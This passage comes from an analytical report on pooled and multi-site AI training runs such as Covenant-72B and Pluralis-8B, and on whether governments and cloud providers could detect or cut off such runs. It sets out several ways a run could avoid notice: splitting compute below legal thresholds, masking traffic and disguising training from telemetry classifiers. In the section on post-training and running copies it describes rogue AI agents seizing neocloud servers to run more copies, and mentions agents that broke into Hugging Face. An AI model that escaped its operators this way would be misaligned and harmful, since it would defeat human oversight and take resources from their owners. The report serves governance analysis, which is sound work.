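| LLM360 K2 (65 billion parameters) | One cluster | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 69.3 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 69.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 8 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 71.3 |

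Covenant-72B comes close to Meta's LLaMA-2-70B with a little over half the computing. It scores higher on two of the seven tests and lower on five, most clearly on the ones about everyday situations and common sense. Rahman writes that it matched LLaMA-2-70B, which slightly overstates the result.

The comparison also favors the newer model. Covenant-72B was trained on newer and better filtered web text, and since Meta trained LLaMA-2, developers have found many other ways to get better performance from the same amount of computing. Lidin and colleagues concede that the comparison is not fully controlled. Their results still rule out the possibility that training over the internet greatly reduced performance, since K2 was trained with a similar amount of computing in a conventional cluster and scored about the same.

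LLaMA-2-70B is a very old model to use as a comparison. Meta released it in July 2023, more than two and a half years before the Covenant-72B report, and it was not the best model even then. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, or 44 times as much as Covenant-72B.

A large FLOP total does not guarantee a capable model. Consilience 40B used about five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 but scored no better than chance on MMLU. Two differences may help explain the low score: Nous Research used a different update rule, DeMo, which exchanges data after every step, and the tested version came from the first run of an ongoing project.

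### Large companies across their own sites

The owners of large data centers face none of the problems with strangers and home connections, and they can lay their own fiber and use the same chips everywhere. Google was early to split training across sites. A page of engineering notes, *multicluster training*, quotes Google executive Thomas Kurian as saying the company trained Gemini "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Google later split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft also wants to link its data centers in different regions for training. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying Microsoft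 had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies.

Epoch AI designed a hypothetical run that would draw 10 gigawatts, more than the capacity of the largest power plant in the United States. It would use 23 sites in the eastern half of the country, each near a gas-fired power plant with spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometers of fiber to link them. In 100 days the run could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known run when Epoch AI made the calculation.

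The sites would not need low-communication training at all. Every batch would take about 5 seconds to process, and the sites would then exchange complete gradients for a model of 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter and 6 petabits per second, the exchange takes

$$\frac{72\ \text{trillion} \times 16\ \text{bits}}{6{,}000\ \text{trillion bits/s}} + 0.024\ \text{s} \approx 0.22\ \text{s}$$

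where the 0.024 seconds are the time that light needs to travel through the fiber. The connections would have to carry 30 times as much as MAREA, a major cable across the Atlantic. Even so, Epoch AI puts the price of the fiber and switches at $410 million, while the data centers and their servers would cost about $240 billion. Permits for construction in many states would probably be a bigger obstacle than the money.

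Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single sites up to about a gigawatt, because they are simpler to run, and to spread out once they want more than 10 gigawatts. Equipment for linking sites is now on sale. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, from November 2026, describes networks from Google, Cisco and Marvell for linking buildings, campuses or regions. In July 2026 the networking company DriveNets (2026) claimed the first commercial long-distance deployment, which joins two clusters 52 miles apart that belong to WhiteFiber, an AI infrastructure provider. The announcement contains no training result, and its performance test compared racks at one site with racks at two sites.

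Runs of this kind are the largest that exist and the easiest to find. They are easy to find because a single company owns or leases every site, and the fiber between sites takes years of planning and public permits. A government would face a harder problem if people without such sites could reach a similar scale.

### Growth and ceilings

In December 2025 Epoch AI compared the largest pooled runs with Grok 4 and found a gap of about 1,000 times in computing. Pooled runs had grown faster, though. Their computing had increased 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while the largest runs overall had grown about 5 times a year. If both rates continued, the gap would close in

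$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln(20/5)} \approx 5\ \text{years}$$

or five and a half by Epoch AI's own calculation.

Growth has been slower lately. Covenant-72B, in March 2026, used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 did about 15 months earlier, which works out to roughly fivefold growth per year. Pluralis-8B came later and was smaller than either. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and a single ambitious project could restore the old pace. But at fivefold growth per year, pooled runs would stay as far behind the leaders as they are now.

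Bandwidth probably did not slow these runs down. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression of INTELLECT-1's updates would have allowed a model eight times as large over the same connections. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so such a run could have used 64 times as much computing. Covenant-72B compressed its updates much more and was seven times as large as INTELLECT-1, but it trained on about the same amount of text. It was short of machines because fewer peers took part than Lidin and colleagues had planned for, so they had to stretch out the training schedule.

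The pool was also smaller than Epoch AI's review suggests. The review puts Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than the largest data centers. At that speed, the run would have taken six days. But 20 peers processed about 236 million tokens in each 21-minute round, so 1.1 trillion tokens needed at least 68 days. With the actual average of 16.9 peers, the run would have taken about 80 days, at 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Epoch AI's figure probably reflects the chips' theoretical speed. Measured by the work the chips actually did, the gap to the largest data centers was closer to 4,000 times than to 300.

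A pooled project could in principle draw on many chips. Epoch AI counts computing power equivalent to 15.7 million H100s worldwide. The largest single site has less than 2% of this, and many of the chips are idle at times. To estimate what share a pooled project might realistically get, Epoch AI looks at two precedents.

The first is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that speed, a network could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about as much as it took to train GPT-4. This ceiling is somewhat optimistic for AI training, because volunteers' computers can run their simulations independently, while replicas of a model have to synchronize and learn less per operation as their number grows.

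The other precedent is Bitcoin, whose participants earn money for running specialized computers. Epoch AI values their equipment at about $30 billion. These machines cannot train a model, but the same money would pay for a gigawatt-scale AI data center, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin is the better comparison for Covenant-72B, which also paid its contributors through a blockchain. But AI training may not attract as much money, because Bitcoin miners receive a currency they can sell at once, while the value of a share in a model depends on whether anybody will pay to use it.

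Epoch AI concludes from these precedents that pooled runs could grow 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that their fast growth could last another three to six years. The second conclusion does not follow from the first, because at 20 times a year, runs would grow 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8 years. Fast growth could last longer only if the ceilings also rose, for instance because chips improved. If pooled runs did reach the Bitcoin ceiling in 2.8 years, the leading runs, growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, would by then use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 16 times as much as the pooled runs. Epoch AI does not expect pooled runs to catch up this decade.

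A pooled project does not have to catch up to matter, however. Rahman cites estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.37 times as much AI computing and training methods become about three times as efficient, so a fixed budget goes four times as far. If that continues, a project that never grows could overcome a 1,000-fold gap in about five years. It and many others would then have models as good as the leading ones of 2025.

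### Whether a large run would stay visible

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think governments can keep track of the most powerful models even if training spreads out. They told Transformer that leading models will need about ten times as much computing in future, which makes the hardware harder to hide. Money, suitable sites and chips are all scarce. Cloud companies also collect data on how customers use their machines, and could share it to prevent anyone from secretly splitting a run among several providers.

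Rahman, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated such runs and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In the simulations, many sites that are each too small to be covered by any proposed registration rule could together exceed every existing or proposed limit on training compute, though the cost rises steeply with the size of the run.

Part of the disagreement arises because Heim and Pilz focus on the leading models, whose training compute grows every year, while Rahman focuses on legal thresholds, which stay fixed unless lawmakers change them. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and California's SB 53 applies from 10²⁶, while Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶. A run can therefore exceed a legal threshold and still use far less compute than the leading models. Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, was about a twentieth of the EU threshold. It would have been monitored under the treaty that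 Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, which would monitor training from 10²² FLOP and ban it above 10²⁴.

Rahman simulated training runs of a kind that nobody is known to have carried out. Rahman calibrated the model on published experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, then extended the results to as many as 250 times more replicas. Covenant-72B, a later run at a larger scale, showed that the model was too pessimistic about compression. Rahman had assumed that an operator could compress updates only 16-fold without much harm, but Covenant-72B managed 146-fold. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact values above 10²⁶ FLOP substantially uncertain.

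Other assumptions favor the evader. The simulated operator has all the text it needs and up to two years to finish, and its machines never send their results late. Rahman acknowledges that two years is a long time to keep a secret. Under today's conditions, the same reasoning about hardware progress suggests that runs should last no longer than about four and a half months, because one started later on better chips would overtake any that went on longer.

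The least convincing part of Rahman's paper is the claim that such models could be as capable as the current leaders. By the paper's own estimates, the largest runs lose most of their value because small sites lack the memory for a model big enough to use the computing well. A legal threshold counts operations whether or not they improve the model, so crossing one shows a gap in the law but is much weaker evidence that the resulting model would be dangerous.

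On present evidence, a secret run of Covenant-72B's size is realistic because it needs only a few hundred chips, an ordinary number for cloud companies. A secret run on the scale of Grok 4 would need about 1,000 times as much computing, before counting any loss of efficiency, and nobody has shown how to acquire that many chips without the sellers or the cloud companies noticing. Whether a run between these sizes, around the European threshold, could stay secret depends on how closely someone tracks who has the chips.

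### Post-training and running copies

The discussion so far has covered pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Post-training, which turns the result into a useful assistant, is easier to distribute, partly because it often takes less computing. Covenant-72B's training for chat used 14.8 billion tokens, about 1.3% of the number in pretraining, and Lidin and colleagues did not distribute it. TheR second reason is that most of the work in reinforcement learning consists of attempts at problems, which each machine can make without waiting for the others.

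Pluralis, the company that built Agora, has gone furthest in this direction. Its *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a system in which ordinary Macs, some of them an ocean away, generate the attempts. This is the company's own account, and the design still depends on a conventional cluster at the center to update the weights.

After INTELLECT-2, a distributed run, Prime Intellect carried out a larger run of the same type, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting. Epoch AI takes INTELLECT-3's success as a sign that bigger distributed runs will follow. But the company's choice to centralize also suggests that a developer with access to a single cluster will usually prefer it, even for the type of training that is easiest to distribute.

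If reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of development, governments may lose some of the signs they now rely on, such as huge buildings and new fiber. Transformer raised this possibility, but Ege Erdil of Epoch AI cautioned in the same article that researchers do not yet understand the new methods well.

Inference, or running a finished model, is easier still to distribute because copies that answer different questions don't need to exchange data. A model too large for one machine can run on several, as Prime Intellect showed when it used scattered machines to generate training data for a project called SYNTHETIC-2.

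This order of difficulty matters for an AI system that escapes its operator's control. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned in September 2026 that the next agents to go rogue would try to take over a neocloud, one of the newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, "to run more copies". He argued that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity. Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026), who had been testing neoclouds' security, quote the warning in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, their comparison of these companies. The agents that broke into Hugging Face make his prediction more plausible, but no AI system is known to have taken over a neocloud.

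Sutskever was talking about copies, which are the right thing to worry about first. An AI system could immediately use each additional server it gained to run another copy, or part of one, without fast links between the servers. The present shortage of chips might limit this. Nanos and colleagues write that the supply of chips for rent "has gone to zero", so an AI system with money would have to wait like other customers, and one that seized busy machines would interrupt a customer who is likely to complain.

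Improving itself by reinforcement learning would be a harder project for such a system. It would need a cluster for the updates, a stock of problems with checkable answers, and enough time for the training to have an effect. Pretraining a successor is the least plausible. Covenant-72B's peers joined voluntarily and were paid, and they still needed about 80 days on well over a hundred chips to produce a model at the level of those from 2023. An AI system that relied on stolen machines would have to keep a similar number of chips for months while their owners tried to get them back.

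## Whether a provider can recognize its share

A provider can cut off only the machines it knows are part of the run. It first has to find out whether a customer's machine is training a model, and then whether that machine is working with others elsewhere on the same run. To judge how much cutting off its machines would matter, the provider would also want to know which model is being trained and how large the whole run is. These questions get harder to answer in roughly that order.

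### What a provider sees

Cloud companies collect a lot of information about their customers without opening any files. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what they record. The account shows a name, a billing address, payment details and the internet addresses from which the customer logs in. The order shows how many chips the customer wants, of which type, and for how long. To keep its equipment running, the company also measures power use, traffic between machines, and traffic in and out of the building. Some companies record how busy each chip and its memory are. Storage bills show how much data the customer keeps.

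A provider that has these records may not examine them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy, although they have the technical means to do so.

Some providers can see less of their customers' activity than others. A colocation company, which rents out space and power for servers that customers own, sees little beyond electricity use and network traffic. A customer who rents a bare server and installs the operating system controls the readings from inside the chips, so the provider may have to rely on the power meter.

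Encryption hides the content of traffic and stored files, but a provider can still see the traffic's volume, timing and destination. Confidential computing also encrypts data in memory while the machine is processing it, so even the machine's owner cannot read the weights, the training text or the code. Cloud companies normally look at little of this data, but confidential computing prevents a provider with a concrete suspicion from checking it.

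| Signal | Is the machine training? | With machines elsewhere? | Which model? | How large is the whole run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment | No | Only if the same customer has other accounts | No | No |
| Chip type, number, rental period | Only whether it could | No | Upper limit on size | Upper limit on this share |
| Chip activity, memory, power | Usually | A hint, from regular pauses | Rough size | This share |
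| Traffic volume and timing | Weak hint | A hint | Rough size, if the method is known | Sometimes |
| Traffic destinations | No | Yes, if the address is known to belong to a run | Yes, if the run is public | Yes, if the run is public |
| Storage use | Weak hint, from regular checkpoints | No | Rough size | No |

### Telling training from other work

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed whether providers could reliably classify workloads from such data as an open question, and noted that customers might try to obscure what they were doing. The most direct test since then is Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026).

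The study took nine readings once per second, all of which Nvidia chips have provided for several generations. They cover how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and how much data enters and leaves the chip. Taking the readings does not measurably slow the machine, and the readings reveal nothing about the content of the work.

Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included physics simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle machines. They fitted a random forest to some of the jobs and then used it to classify others it had not seen. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 400. Its inputs were averages, such as mean power, and patterns over time, such as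 how regularly the readings repeated.

The program was right 98.2% of the time with 30 seconds of readings, and almost as accurate with 5 seconds. It identified 98.9% of the training and misclassified 3.06% of the other work as training. When the researchers left one chip model out of the data the program learned from, it was still right more than 99% of the time on that model, so a provider might not have to retrain the program for every new chip. Deliberately disguised training was harder to recognize, and in the worst case the program identified only 43% of it.

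The largest machines in the test had eight data center chips, as does a typical peer in the Covenant-72B run, so their size is a less serious limitation here than it would be for studying a giant cluster. A more important weakness is that the jobs lasted less than three minutes on average and none was low-communication training between sites. A replica that works alone for 20 minutes does the same thing as an ordinary training job on one server, so the program would probably recognize it, but the study did not test this.

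Rahman and Tajdari also make a physical argument that training is hard to hide. Computing the gradients takes about twice as many operations as running the model forward, so training on a text takes about three times as much energy as reading it. But a provider does not know how much text a machine has processed, so it cannot tell a slow training job from a fast inference job by energy alone. The program also has to rely on the pattern of the readings.

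A provider that checks only whether its machines are training will miss most of a reinforcement learning run. In INTELLECT-2, the machines that generated attempts at problems did about four fifths of the computing. They only ran the model, so a perfect classifier would label their work as inference.

Identifying the model is harder still. Rahman and Tajdari mention WAVE, a 2026 system that can tell families of models apart during inference with 87 to 93% accuracy. Its measurements make the workload take at least 13 times as long, so no provider could use it all the time. Even knowing a model's structure would not identify the run, because many models, including Covenant-72B, have much the same design as Meta's Llama 3.

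### What low-communication training hides

Ordinary training across several sites produces so much traffic that no provider could overlook it. Seferis and Fist expect traffic to expose low-communication training too. They argue that a training job normally has no reason to exchange data with the outside world, so a provider should be suspicious of any that does, especially at regular intervals. They think training a leading model would still produce very large, detectable traffic even if that traffic were cut a thousandfold. They admit that detection would fail if the sites hardly needed to communicate at all.

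Covenant-72B came closer to that case than the experiments they had in mind. The 2 GB that each peer uploaded per 21-minute round average out to

$$\frac{15.9\ \text{billion bits}}{1{,}270\ \text{s}} \approx 12.5\ \text{Mbit/s}$$

This comes to about 135 GB a day, an ordinary amount for a cloud customer. A developer who trains a model of the same size at a single site and copies the weights to another company's storage once a day sends 145 GB. Keeping a copy elsewhere is sensible practice, so regular outside traffic from a training job is weaker evidence of a distributed run than Seferis and Fist suggest.

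The traffic comes in bursts, which the average hides. Lidin and colleagues list limits for each peer of 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads. But at 110 megabits per second, the 2 GB upload would take 145 seconds, and the whole exchange took only 70. The numbers fit much better if the limits are in megabytes. A provider would then see downloads of about 4 gigabits per second for roughly a minute every 21 minutes, and the chips would be mostly idle during that minute. The bursts would be easy to spot on a minute-by-minute graph but wouldn't show up in a daily total.

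A provider that recognized the training method could also estimate the size of the whole run by comparing one customer's downloads with its uploads. When Covenant-72B had 20 contributors, each downloaded about 38 GB per round and uploaded 2 GB. The download was about 19 times the upload because there were 19 other contributors. This does not work for designs such as Decoupled DiLoCo, in which each site receives one combined update however many sites there are.

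Newer methods remove some of these signs as a side effect of making training faster. Streaming DiLoCo, for example, produces neither a large burst nor a pause. An operator who wants to avoid attention can also make the traffic less distinctive.

Traffic destinations were not much help in the Covenant-72B run either. The peers exchanged updates through storage at Cloudflare, a large internet company, instead of connecting to one another. A provider that looked for connections between its customer and chips at another cloud company would have found none.

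Rahman is pessimistic about monitoring traffic because the small sites in the simulated runs above $10^{25}$ FLOP each needed less than 40 megabits per second, and an average American household can upload at 57 megabits per second. He adds that a regulator who found one such site might still be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run.

### Open runs and concealed ones

Most of these difficulties disappear when the run is open. Anyone could join Covenant-72B, and every participant could see where the others' storage was. The list of peer IDs and the model's name and size were public. A provider could have checked whether it hosted a peer by joining, or asking someone who had, and noting when new updates appeared in each storage location. It could then have compared those times with when its own customers sent out 2 GB. A single match might be a coincidence, but with about 68 rounds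 a day, the provider could have looked for repeated matches.

Asking the customer would have been simpler, since people who take part in an open project usually have no reason to deny it.

Even in an open run, a provider can misjudge how much its share matters. Covenant-72B had an average of 24.4 active peers, but only 16.9 contributed to the model. A validator, a program that scores the updates, rejected the others or held them in reserve. In an average round, nearly a third of the active peers therefore trained without changing the model, though from outside their servers would have looked just like the rest.

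In a concealed run, the provider has no list to compare with. It can probably tell that a customer's server is training a model, and it may notice regular traffic to a storage company, but other companies hold the evidence that would connect the server to a larger run.

### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose, for illustration, that a provider rents out 10,000 servers with eight chips each. Ten servers belong to a concealed run, 3,000 do ordinary training, and 6,990 do other work. The provider applies a classifier with the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, then picks out the flagged servers that have regular traffic with the outside. Suppose, again for illustration, that this second check catches 90% of the servers in the concealed run and wrongly picks out 5% of the rest.

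| | Servers | Flagged as training | Also flagged for traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed run | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Ordinary training | 3,000 | 2,967 | 148 |
| Other work | 6,990 | 214 | 11 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,191 | 168 |

After the first check, only about one in 320 flagged servers belongs to the concealed run. Even a perfect classifier would only improve this to one in 301, because nearly all of the 3,010 servers it flagged would be doing legitimate training. The second check raises the proportion to about one in 19.

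A list of 168 servers is short enough for staff to call the customers or review their accounts. It is a poor basis for shutting anything down, since 159 of the servers have nothing to do with the run. The length of the list depends heavily on the invented 5%. If 20% of ordinary customers had similar traffic, the list would contain 645 servers.

The provider can adjust the classifier to suit its purpose. Rahman and Tajdari point out that it produces a probability, so a regulator looking for secret training could set a low threshold, while a cloud company that wants to avoid disturbing its customers could set a high one. Using readings from a whole day would also remove many random errors, but it would not help with a type of legitimate work that always resembles training.

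### Splitting a run below the thresholds

Governments have mostly tried to avoid this sorting problem by asking only about very large jobs, which gives operators an incentive to split their jobs up. Researchers call such splitting compute structuring, after the practice of dividing a bank deposit into smaller ones to stay below a reporting limit. An operator can run the pieces in sequence, passing partly trained weights from one account to the next, or in parallel, using low-communication training.

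Nobody designed Covenant-72B to evade a threshold, but it shows how small the pieces can be. Divided among the average number of contributing peers, its computing comes to

$$\frac{4.8 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}}{16.9} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP each}$$

That is about 1/350 of the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP and 1/3,500 of California's $10^{26}$. It exceeds the $10^{22}$ at which monitoring would begin under the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed. But peers came and went, and at least 70 took part over the whole run, so the average peer did at most $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, which is below the treaty's threshold too.

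The same treaty would also require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A Covenant-72B peer would have had to register, because its eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s. A limit on hardware can catch a share that a limit on total computing misses, although it also covers a great many small customers.

Seferis and Fist propose a procedure for detecting structuring. The provider first compares each job with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connection between servers. It labels a job "training" if it exceeds all three, "potentially training" if it exceeds one or two, and "non-training" if it exceeds none. The provider then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs that run one after another, or that run in parallel and exchange a lot of data. If the sum is above the legal threshold, someone inspects the customer.

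A provider would not notice a Covenant-72B peer at the first step. For a legal threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of $10^{24}$ per job, about 35 times the average peer's share. Their speed limit is meant to make training a leading model take at least three years. That works out to about $10^{18}$ operations per second, and the peer's eight B200s reach less than $2 \times 10^{16}$ even in theory. The limit on connections does not apply, because a single server needs no fast link to another. The provider would therefore label a job that consisted entirely of training as "non-training".

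Seferis and Fist want to catch leading models, and they expect each piece of such a run to be large. They argue from assumptions, without an experiment. One assumption is that fewer than ten companies can host the training of a leading model, which matters less when an operator can use many small pieces. Their second step adds up jobs by customer, so it can also miss a pooled run, whose peers are different customers and may all have identified themselves truthfully.

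The limit on data exchange is also hard to choose. Seferis and Fist would set it a few orders of magnitude below the traffic of ordinary training. Covenant-72B uploaded about 4,400 times less data than ordinary training would have, so a limit 1,000 times below ordinary traffic would have missed it. A limit 10,000 times below would have caught it, but also many customers who were only backing up their work.

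In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues considered structuring, or splitting a run to stay below the threshold, easy to detect when one company hosts all the pieces, even in different data centers, and much harder across companies. But they argued that an operator would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold and would struggle to find that many with enough capacity. This still makes sense for a leading model, but any company with a few eight-chip servers to rent has enough capacity to host part of a run of Covenant-72B's size.

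GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a report on export controls, recommended that the authorities also monitor computing below the thresholds, partly to notice structuring. This would address the weakness, but most of a cloud company's customers are below the thresholds, so monitoring them would bring back the problem of false alarms.

Executive Order 14110, in force in the United States from October 2023 to January 2025, required companies to report large computing clusters. It defined these as machines in one data center with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a total capacity of $10^{20}$ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The Commerce Department later proposed raising the link threshold to 300 gigabits per second. Covenant-72B peers uploaded, on average, 8,000 times slower than the original link threshold, so neither version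 would have applied to a run of this kind, however large, unless one of its sites was large enough to qualify by itself. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the order also asked companies to report large cloud computing jobs by foreign customers.

### Knowing the customer

If the job itself reveals little, the provider can look at who ordered it. Banks have to verify their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules, and in 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar scheme for companies that rent out AI computing. Heim and colleagues then described cloud companies as record keepers and verifiers for governments, and sometimes as enforcers. Building on both ideas, Seferis and Fist want providers to identify each customer and report large jobs to a central body, which could use code numbers instead of names.

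Identity checks would help most against one operator with many accounts, because a provider could add up the operator's usage across them. They also give the provider someone to contact. Tan warns that anonymous shell companies can hide who really owns a business, and Kryś and colleagues say that work on identity-check schemes is too slow to keep up with the new training methods. The checks do little about a pooled run, whose contributors may all give their real names. If an intruder or an AI system has taken over an account, the records identify the account's rightful owner instead of whoever is controlling it.

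As of June 2026, US cloud companies had no binding duty to verify their customers, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). CNAS thinks they probably collect some information anyway, especially about their largest customers, but calls this informal awareness.

Congress has been working on bills that would change this, mainly to keep Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department treat remote use of a chip like an export. If the department then issued rules, Tan explains, providers would have to verify that neither their buyers nor the end users were under restrictions, and could face civil and criminal penalties. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. A milder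 bill, the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would allow providers to report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to the news agency IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

Without waiting for Congress, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on November 16, 2026 that tightens controls on remote access to advanced chips, including through data centers in third countries. Mint's account of the rule mentions no duty to verify every customer or to report training jobs. A day later, the department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

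These measures concern the customer's nationality and legal status. A contributor from a permitted country who adds a rented server to someone else's run would pass all the checks, and the provider would not have to ask what the server was for. Tan suggests starting strict audits when a customer rents more than a certain amount of computing. That would keep costs bearable for cloud companies, but a customer with a single eight-chip server would probably fall below the limit.

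## Which shared parts a run depends on

One contributor's server can look like any other customer's, and losing it may barely affect the run. But the pooled runs so far have also relied on shared services that all the contributors need, such as a storage company or a server that admits new contributors. These services are few and easier to identify than the contributors, and in some designs losing one would stop the whole run.

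### Covenant-72B

The Covenant-72B peers exchanged updates through Cloudflare's R2 storage service. Each peer had its own bucket, a kind of online folder, and shared the bucket's location and credentials. Lidin and colleagues preferred this to direct connections because peers can upload whenever they are ready.

The buckets belonged to many different peers, but Cloudflare hosted all of them. Closing one bucket would have removed only one peer, while closing them all would have stopped the exchange at the end of the current round, within about 20 minutes. Cloudflare was also the only company that handled the whole exchange. With 20 contributors each downloading 38 GB per round, its servers sent about 52 terabytes a day for this one run, and each peer's provider could see only a twentieth of that. But Cloudflare had no particular reason to add up the traffic of unrelated customers.

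The peers also had to agree on which updates to average, since replicas that average different sets diverge. A validator chose the updates using a program called Gauntlet, which applied a peer's update to the model and measured how much the error fell on a few texts. Each peer was assigned its own share of the data. A peer whose update reduced the error more on random texts than on its assigned ones had probably copied someone else's work, so it received a negative score. Testing every update this way would have taken too long, so the validator tested a few peers per round and kept a running ranking.

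If the validator had disappeared, the peers would still have had one another's updates, but no shared way to choose which ones to use. They could have agreed to average all of them, which would have meant trusting strangers. They could also have started a new validator on any server able to hold the model, but without a saved copy of the ranking, it would have had to rank the peers again from scratch.

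The last shared part was Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own currency, TAO, for AI work. It is divided into subnets with different tasks, and Subnet 3 coordinated and paid Covenant-72B's peers. Halting the blockchain would have stopped payments and new registrations, but it would not have affected the buckets or the weights.

Even if all three services had shut down together, any one peer could have resumed the run from where it stopped, because the services held no part of the model that the peers lacked.

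### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B was much more centralized than the other run, although its hundreds of consumer graphics cards make it look less so. Avraham and colleagues write that no single entity orchestrates the cluster, but they concede that this run "was not decentralized" and needed specific machines operated by Pluralis.

To join the run, contributors had to go through the Authorizer, a single server that checked their hardware, connection and software and assigned them a stage of the model. Anyone could apply, but the run had room for only about 60 contributors at a time. Of the 612 applicants, counted by internet address, 404 never got in.

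The Authorizer gave each admitted machine a short-lived, signed digital pass. Machines check each other's passes themselves when they connect, so training does not stop immediately if the Authorizer goes offline. But once the passes expire, the machines start to refuse one another's connections. Pluralis can also remove a single contributor by not renewing its pass.

Pluralis also kept the first and last of the model's seven stages, which together contain 12 of its 32 layers, only on its own machines. The model could not take in text or produce predictions without them. The contributors never held those layers, so they could not have rebuilt the model even by pooling everything they had. Pluralis could train without the contributors, and ran the first 5,000 training steps entirely on its own machines.

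These machines made up a large part of the run, although Avraham and colleagues call them "a small set". After the run opened to the public, Pluralis had 44 machines in the seven stages, and contributors had about 60. Of Pluralis's machines, the 24 in the first and last stages supplied 30% of the run's theoretical computing power. If the other 20 were of the same type, Pluralis supplied about 56%. The first and last stages ran on cloud machines, so if one company hosted either stage, it could have stopped the run without touching any volunteer's computer.

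In the five middle stages, contributors trained alongside Pluralis machines, but only the Pluralis machines averaged the weights. In a test, the team removed four of these machines in the middle of an exchange, and the following exchanges were complete again. Losing all of them would probably have made most contributors drop out within 40 minutes, because each contributor's software shuts itself down if two of its last three exchanges fail, and exchanges took place every 20 steps, or about every 17 minutes.

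Some shared services hardly mattered. The Health Monitor, a program that tracked which machines were present, was briefly offline in May 2026, and training continued without it.

Checkpoint storage is a less obvious dependency. Pluralis saved checkpoints to cloud storage every 500 steps, or about every seven hours, and new contributors loaded their part of the model from there. Without that storage, training could continue but nobody new could join. Contributors left 607 times in about five weeks, or roughly 18 times a day, so without replacements a pool of 60 would have shrunk noticeably within a day or two.

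### Earlier runs

INTELLECT-1 had no equivalent of the R2 buckets, because its peers combined their updates directly with one another. According to Kryś and colleagues, a replacement machine could also get its instructions from the machines already in the run. Whoever kept the list of approved contributors for INTELLECT-1 or Consilience 40B could still turn newcomers away, but this alone would not have stopped the machines already at work.

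### How long a cut would last

The table gives a rough idea of what switching off each service could achieve. The times in the last column are estimates based on the two designs, assuming the operator wants to continue the run.

| Service | Who runs it | Who else could cut it off | What stops first | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B: buckets | The peers | Cloudflare | Exchange of updates | Hours to days |
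| Covenant-72B: validator | Probably Covenant AI | The company that hosts it | Common selection of updates | Hours |
| Covenant-72B: blockchain | Bittensor | Its core developers | Payments and registrations | Weeks, for a new payment system |
| Pluralis-8B: Authorizer | Pluralis | Its cloud company | Admissions, then connections | Hours |
| Pluralis-8B: first and last stages | Pluralis | Their cloud companies | All training | Hours to days |
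| Pluralis-8B: averaging machines | Pluralis | Their cloud companies | Averaging between replicas | Hours to days |
| Pluralis-8B: checkpoint storage | Pluralis | The storage company | New contributors' downloads | Hours |

Most of these times are short because the services are ordinary software on rented machines. Pluralis has an internal tool that rents servers from several cloud companies, installs the programs and connects them. It also supports resuming a run, so if one cloud company closed Pluralis's account, it could probably rebuild the same setup at another.

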